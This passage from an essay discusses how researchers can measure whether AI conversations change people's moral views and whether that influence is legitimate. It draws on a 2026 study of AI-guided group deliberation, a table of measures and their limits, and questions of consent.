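Consistency can also come from applying a rule too rigidly. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the AI models put obeying the law above keeping a promise in every dilemma where the two conflicted. Many people would think this wrong if the promise were to hide a refugee from an unjust government.

Researchers can also score how people reason instead of what they conclude. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a disputed policy, such as police use of facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that took no side and asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

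An AI model then scored the discussions on matters such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that had reflected in writing. The same model ran the chatbot, so its scores may have been biased towards habits the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another model, and people checked a sample of 108 messages.

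A similar score could help a researcher distinguish a thoughtful conversation with a persuasive AI from a hurried one. But the index also gives higher scores for attempts to build consensus, and someone who refuses to compromise over cruelty to animals isn't necessarily reasoning badly.

Ana could pass all these checks at 60, and someone else could pass them at 10. Passing would show that each holds a stable, considered view that doesn't depend on which AI they met, but not which of them is right.

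### What each measure can replace

| Measure | What it can replace | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Belief ratings with a control group | People's own reports of whether and how far a group's views changed | Whether the AI changed a particular person's view |
| Retest with a control group | People's predictions of whether the change will last | Whether it lasted for good reasons |
| Actions | Statements of what people intend to do | What they believe |
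| Answers scored against known facts | People's own sense that they have learned the truth | Whether they would judge moral questions well |
| Side-swaps, rewording and similar cases | People's assurances that their moral view is well considered | Which moral view is correct |
| Checks on the AI's methods | Approval, as evidence that the methods were sound | Whether the person accepts those methods |

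Measurements are better than people's own reports at detecting a change in a group's beliefs, estimating its size and testing whether it lasts. Researchers can also use them to test whether people are moving towards the truth, but only on questions whose answers are known. Moral questions allow only partial checks, and a view that fails these checks deserves less trust.

No measure in the table is enough to judge one person's case, because none reveals what Ana would have thought without the AI. A researcher could combine the transcript, the AI's instructions, Ana's answers to similar cases and her account of what moved her. Her account may be mistaken, but it may include things no one else knows, such as a childhood zoo visit that the breeding figures reminded her of. Experiments can show how often people in her position approve of methods that were in fact manipulative, which would help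 the researcher decide how much weight to give her approval as evidence.

It is harder still to establish that the influence was legitimate. A transcript in which the AI is honest counts in its favour, and if Ana's acceptance is part of what makes the view hers, only she can give it. But her acceptance may not be enough, since Cara accepted the operation too. The timing of her acceptance also matters. Medical ethicists commonly require consent before treatment and hold that manipulation can invalidate it. A surgeon who operates without asking has no consent, even if the patient is grateful afterwards. If an AI developer needs people's permission before trying to change their moral views, Ana's later approval can show that she doesn't object, but not that she gave permission.
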